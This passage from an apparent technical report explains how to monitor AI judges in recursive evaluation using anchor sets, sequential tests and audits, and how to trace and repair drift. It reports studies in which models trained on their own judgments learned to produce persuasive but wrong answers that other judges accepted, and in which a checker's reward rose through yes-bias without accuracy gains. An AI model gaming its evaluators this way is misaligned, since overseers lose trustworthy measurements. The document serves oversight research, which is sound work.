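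A second e-process tracks this gap. Its baseline is the original judge's average gap over the whole set, so a judge that always scored a little high doesn't cause an alarm. There is one bet for each scoring criterion and each direction, or ten bets for five criteria. To keep the total false-alarm risk at 10%, a bet has to reach \$100 to raise the alarm.

A stricter judge also lowers the product's scores, so it can set off the product alarm before the company has re-scored enough anchors to detect the change in the judge. The company therefore waits for a fixed number of items before assigning blame. If the anchor alarm has sounded by then, the company blames the judge. Otherwise it blames the product.

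The experiments used two public datasets, HelpSteer2 (answers from AI assistants) and TL;DR (summaries of online posts). Each simulated stream had 1,200 items. At item 300, either the judge changed, the product got worse, both happened, or neither did. Each of these four cases had 60 runs. Unless stated otherwise, the judge re-scored one of 200 anchors after every fifth item.

| Change in the judge | What the row counts | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
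|---|---|---|---|
| New version, slightly more generous | Change detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt, wait of 50 items | Judge blamed | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt, wait of 150 items | Judge blamed | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt, wait of 300 items | Judge blamed | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Large artificial drop in scores | Product wrongly blamed | 0 of 120 | 6 of 120 |
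| Same drop, 50 anchors, one every 20 items | Product wrongly blamed | 98 of 120 | 112 of 120 |

The new version of the judge changed the average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Detecting the change typically took 500 to 550 items, or a little over 100 re-scored anchors. The company never attributed the change to the product, but this was partly guaranteed because the product alarm responds only to falling scores and the new judge gave higher ones.

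The stricter prompt is the harder test. In half of the 120 runs the product had also got worse, and under the rule, blaming the judge still counts as correct in those runs. So finding the judge at fault doesn't rule out a problem with the product, and someone has to examine the product again once the judge is reliable.

With too few anchors, the company blamed the product for most changes in the judge, because the product alarm sounded about 300 items before the anchor alarm. Auditing more live work makes this mistake more common unless the company also re-scores anchors more often or waits longer. If the judge is a model, the company could instead re-score the whole anchor set as soon as the product alarm sounds, which takes only 200 calls.

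Simpler tests on the same anchors did badly. Repeating a z-test on recent scores caused false alarms in 75% of the unchanged HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of the unchanged TL;DR streams. A Page-Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM, kept false alarms to 8% and 3% after calibration on 60 unchanged streams, but it detected the new version in only 8% and 40% of runs.

Because the e-process tracks the average gap, it can miss a judge whose verdicts change without becoming more generous or stricter overall. On HelpSteer2's correctness criterion, the two versions gave the same score to just 70% of the answers, even though their average scores differed by only 0.008. For yes-or-no verdicts, an organization should therefore count how many anchor verdicts have flipped in each direction.

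### Anchors for each level

The following adaptation to recursive evaluation is a proposal that nobody appears to have tested. Each level gets its own anchor set, drawn at random from judgments made during a good period. An anchor contains everything the original judge saw, including the exact material from the level below. Several experts decide the correct verdict in advance. They also check the material against the original source and leave out anchors with faulty material, so that any mistake on an anchor comes from the level being tested.

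At intervals, the current judges and their current assistant judge the anchors again, and experts audit the same anchors blind. Both groups should receive the anchors mixed in with ordinary work. The tasks and inputs are old, so harder tasks and worse material from lower levels cannot affect the results. Each anchor should go to a different person every time, because people may remember it.

A second, smaller set of anchors could contain faulty material. It would show whether the judges have become easier to mislead, which ordinary work rarely tests.

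Schools' testing programs use both halves of this design. They mix responses that experts have already scored in with live ones, according to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*. If a rater departs too far from the experts, the program may retrain the rater, rescore their work or dismiss them. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes *trend scoring*, in which raters rescore a sample of responses from an earlier occasion, which can show whether scoring has become stricter or more lenient.

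The choice of sample can make experts seem to have changed when they haven't. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) shows that agreement rates and t-tests on rescored samples can be substantially misleading. Suppose an organization builds an anchor set for level 4 from 100 single audits, 50 in which the expert disputed the verdict and 50 in which the expert accepted it. If 13.8% of the level's verdicts are wrong and experts err 10% of the time, about 41% of those disputes were mistaken. Experts who audit the set again with the same accuracy will dispute about 34 verdicts instead of 50, so they will seem to have become more lenient. In a random sample of audits, the expected share of disputed verdicts is 21% both times.

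Anchors can also go out of date. If the organization changes its idea of a sound review, judges who follow the new standard will appear to fail on the old anchors. *Who Drifted* recommends relabeling the anchors periodically, which also means measuring a new baseline.

### Reading the results

When a chart raises an alarm at some level, the organization can compare the anchor results with those from the good period and examine recent work at that level:

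| Judges on the anchors | Experts on the anchors | Recent work | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| More errors | As before | Any | Changed judges, assistant or software |
| As before | More errors | Any | Changed experts |
| As before | As before | More faulty or muddled material from below | Worse inputs |
| As before | As before | Sound material, more hard tasks | Harder tasks |
| More errors | More errors | Any | Both groups have changed, or the anchors are out of date |
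| As before | As before | No change in material or difficulty | Chance, or a kind of work missing from the anchors |

An alarm can have more than one cause, so a change on the anchors doesn't rule out worse inputs. To check the inputs, experts who know the source rate the coherence of a sample of the recent material. To check for a change in difficulty, the organization compares disagreement rates within groups of equally hard tasks, as in a risk-adjusted chart. If the rates for easy and hard findings are each unchanged, a change in the mix of findings has caused the alarm.

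*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes another way to allow for difficulty. Each week, a panel labels about 300 explanations that an AI judge has already assessed. The judge passes if its agreement with the majority is no more than two standard deviations below the average panel member's. In a week of hard cases, the panel members agree less too, so the requirement falls. But it also falls if they become careless. If their average agreement drops from 90% to 85% and the standard deviation rises from 3 to 5 points, the judge needs 75% agreement instead of 84%. Anchors would reveal that the panel had changed.

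The software that records verdicts belongs in the first row because it can change results unnoticed. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, two AI judges debated, and their final verdicts were up to 32 percentage points more accurate than their first-round verdicts. However, whenever the software could not read a first-round verdict, it recorded answer A. The researchers had not kept the raw responses, so they could not tell how much of the gain was due to the debate. An audit log should therefore also contain the assistant's raw output, whether the software could read it, and any default verdict the software filled in.

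### Tracing the alarm at level 4

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the disagreement rate at level 4 rises from its baseline of 12% to 21%. The organization has its judges and experts evaluate 200 anchors again and counts how often their verdicts differ from the settled ones.

| | Wrong in the good period | Wrong after the alarm | Newly wrong | Newly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 17 (8.5%) | 28 (14%) | 20 | 9 |
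| Experts | 8 (4%) | 20 (10%) | 15 | 3 |

If the judges' and experts' mistakes are unrelated, error rates of 8.5% and 4% produce a disagreement rate of about 12%, and error rates of 14% and 10% produce about 21%. The changes in error rates on the anchors therefore account for the whole rise, without any contribution from the critiques or the findings. If only the experts' error rate had changed, disagreement would have reached about 17%, so that change explains roughly half the rise.

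The evidence that the experts got worse is also stronger than the evidence that the judges did. If the experts were no worse than before, there would be a less than 1% chance of their 18 changed verdicts splitting at least as unevenly as 15 to 3. The same chance for the judges' 20 to 9 split is about 6%. The organization should find out whether one expert made most of the new mistakes and give the experts clearer instructions. It should test the judges on more anchors before it replaces their assistant.

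### Errors that judges and experts share

Anchors and audits both depend on experts who can recognize a bad judgment. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows how training can produce errors that judges miss. A small language model, Qwen3 4B, answered a set of school mathematics problems several times each, judged its answers without an answer key, and then learned to prefer the kind it had accepted. The share of its answers that the model accepted rose from 72% to 94% over the training, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%, as measured against an answer key not used in training.

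Zhou had deliberately kept the accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning at length. This left room for a large gap between the acceptance rate and the accuracy, because the gap can be no larger than the share of wrong answers. In a version with full reasoning, where the model started out 84% accurate, the gap was only about 9 percentage points.

Other judges missed the same errors. Zhou had models from three developers judge the answers and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. On average over three training runs, this panel accepted 44% of the model's wrong answers before the training and 65% after.

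Recursive reward modeling can have the same problem, because each assistant learns from verdicts that earlier assistants helped to reach. The assistant that writes critiques at level 3 may learn to write ones that are persuasive but unsound. Judges at level 4 would then accept them, and so would experts who see only the critiques, so the disagreement rate would stay the same or even fall.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gives a formula for this. Let $b$ be the judge's bias in favor of the work and $\lambda$ the share of this bias that the auditor also has. If training raises $b$ by $\Delta b$, the audit overstates the true improvement by $\lambda\,\Delta b$ on average. An auditor whose errors are unrelated to the judge's has $\lambda = 0$, and one who fully shares the judge's bias has $\lambda = 1$.

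Zhou's results allow a rough estimate of $\lambda$. In the training run with detailed figures, accuracy did not rise, but an audit by Google's Gemma 3 12B would have shown an improvement of about 12 points, and one by Meta's Llama 3.1 8B about 5 points. That makes $\lambda$ about 0.6 for Gemma and about 0.25 for Llama.

This calculation was possible only because Zhou had an answer key. As Chen and colleagues point out, estimating $\lambda$ requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's bias, such as a program that tests the work, a set of items with known answers, or an expert panel with measured agreement. Open-ended work often has no such reference.

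In Zhou's experiment, a judge told to work out the answer again still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1%. Experts could do something similar in a from-source audit by writing down their own view of a finding before they read the assisted review. This is stricter than hiding the judge's verdict from them, because the review itself could mislead them.

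The method works only if the judge can solve the problem. Qwen3 4B could solve 93% of these problems when it was free to reason. In a separate test on programming problems, writing a solution first made a smaller model a worse judge, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

### Levels that are too hard for experts

At the highest levels, experts may not be able to work out the right answer either. If no expert can establish whether a whole research report is sound, level 5 can't have anchors with settled verdicts. A low disagreement rate there would mean little, because the experts might be accepting whatever looks plausible.

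If experts contradict one another in double audits almost as often as they would by guessing, that is a warning sign, and more audits will help little. Suppose experts err 40% of the time, independently of the judges, and 10% of the judges' verdicts are wrong. With 200 audits, the estimate of the judges' error rate would have a margin of error of about 34 percentage points either way. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 9,400 audits, even if the organization knew the experts' error rate exactly.

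The organization can still audit the parts of a judgment that experts can check, such as whether a statistic matches its source. It can also plant known errors in reports and see whether the judges notice. Neither method measures how often the overall verdict is wrong, so the organization should not treat a level checked only in these ways as monitored.

### Judgments that no expert checks

Failures can also go unnoticed in work that never reaches an expert. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) studies a company that uses automatic scores to decide which changes to make to an AI product. The company adopts changes with very good scores and drops those with very bad ones. It tests only the changes in between on real users, so it never learns how the ones it adopted without a test turned out.

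In Schultzberg's simulation, the best scores stop predicting success after a certain date, as they might if developers learned to raise the score without improving the product. The simulated company adopts about 19 of 150 proposed changes per period without a user test. The share of these that don't help users, or that harm them, rises to 31%, although the adoption rule is supposed to keep it to at most 10%. A monitor that used only the regular user tests detected the problem in 1.7% of runs. When the company also tested a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have adopted untested, which took about 27 extra tests, the monitor detected the problem in 96% of runs, usually within about four periods.

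Errors in the scores pushed some affected changes into the tested group, so the simulated failure was not entirely confined to untested changes. Schultzberg proves that no test on the remaining data can detect a failure that is entirely confined to untested changes.

A recursive evaluator has the same weakness if experts audit only the judgments that look doubtful. An assistant that learns to make bad work look clearly good will then have its errors go unchecked. Experts must therefore also audit a random sample of the judgments that look fine.

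### What to do after an alarm

The organization should first stop training new assistants on the suspect verdicts. It can then estimate when the failure began. On a CUSUM chart, the simplest estimate is when the score last left zero. This can be off by dozens of audits, so it helps to check the log for an update to the assistant, a new expert or a new type of report around that time. Experts can also re-audit older judgments in batches, working backward until the disagreement rate looks normal.

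The CUSUM takes about 145 audits on average to detect a rise to 21%. If experts audit one judgment in 20, level 4 will have made about 2,900 judgments by then, and many of them may need another look. If it was the experts who changed, their recent audits need repeating instead.

The organization also has to recheck higher-level judgments that relied on faulty ones, using the links in the audit log to find them. If each verdict on a whole report rests on three reviews, and 14% of reviews are wrong independently of one another, about 36% of those verdicts rest on at least one wrong review. Rechecking should start at the lowest affected level, because a new judgment at level 5 is of little use until someone has corrected the reviews beneath it. Correcting the verdicts doesn't repair an assistant already trained on them, so the organization must also retrain that assistant or go back to an earlier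 version.

Until level 4 is reliable again, the organization can cap the evaluator at level 3. People then judge findings and reports using level 3's critiques and the original pages. This is slower, so they may have to judge only the most important reports.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* gives an example of how to repair the judge. When the weekly check fails, the team adjusts the judge's scoring instructions using an enlarged set of labeled examples. A person must approve the new instructions before the team uses them, and the team keeps the old ones in case it needs to go back. *PromptOps* notes that a prompt that fixes known failures may cause new errors on cases the judge used to get right. The test after a repair should therefore include ordinary cases as well as the ones that went wrong.

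It should also use anchors that played no part in the repair. If a team tests ten equally good versions on the same 200 anchors and keeps the one with the fewest errors, luck alone can lower that version's measured error rate by up to about 3 percentage points. The effect is smaller if the versions tend to fail on the same anchors.

Level 4 should requalify only if the audits show that its disagreement rate is below the limit, not just if they fail to show that it is above. Showing that a rate is below the limit can take many audits. With a true rate of 10% and a limit of 15%, a level has only about a 65% chance of passing a test with 200 audits.

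### Using human-checked items to decide when to stop

*RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) used a small set of human-checked items to decide when a judge should stop training on its own evaluations. The method uses one model in two roles instead of a series of levels. The judge decides whether an answer meets each rule on a checklist. A copy of the model acts as the checker and rates the judge's reasoning from 0 to 4, which is the only reward in training. The copy is updated at every step, so both roles change together.

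In an early version, the checker also answered yes or no. The model learned to say yes more often, and its reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70 while its accuracy stayed at 73%. With ratings from 0 to 4, accuracy rose from 72% to 79%.

Even then, training can go on too long. Liu and colleagues therefore monitored the model on 100 prompts with human-checked answers, which they never used as a reward. They combined the judge's accuracy $A$ with the checker's average error $e$, as a share of the 0–4 scale:

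$$V = \frac{A + 2(1-e)}{3}$$

The checker is counted twice because training compares the ratings of two attempts, and either rating may be wrong. For Qwen3.5 9B, $V$ peaked near step 130 of 200.

| Test | Before training | Near step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the hardest rules, 100 human-checked prompts | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Accuracy on all rules, same prompts | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
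| Accuracy on medical answers | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Correlation with human ratings of summaries | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

On the hardest rules, the model was still improving at step 200, but its accuracy on all the rules and its agreement with people about summaries had fallen below their starting levels. The checker's ratings had been getting less accurate since about step 130, so $V$ fell even though the judge's accuracy on the human-checked rules kept rising.

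With only 100 prompts, $V$ is imprecise. Its peak was 0.742, with a 95% interval from 0.685 to 0.797, so $V$ can identify a good range of steps but not the best one. Stopping early also mattered less for a larger model, Qwen3.6 27B, which lost less than two points on any accuracy test after its best step. A recursive evaluator could apply the same idea at each level by tracking both the judges and the experts on its anchors, and stop training an assistant when either group starts to get worse.
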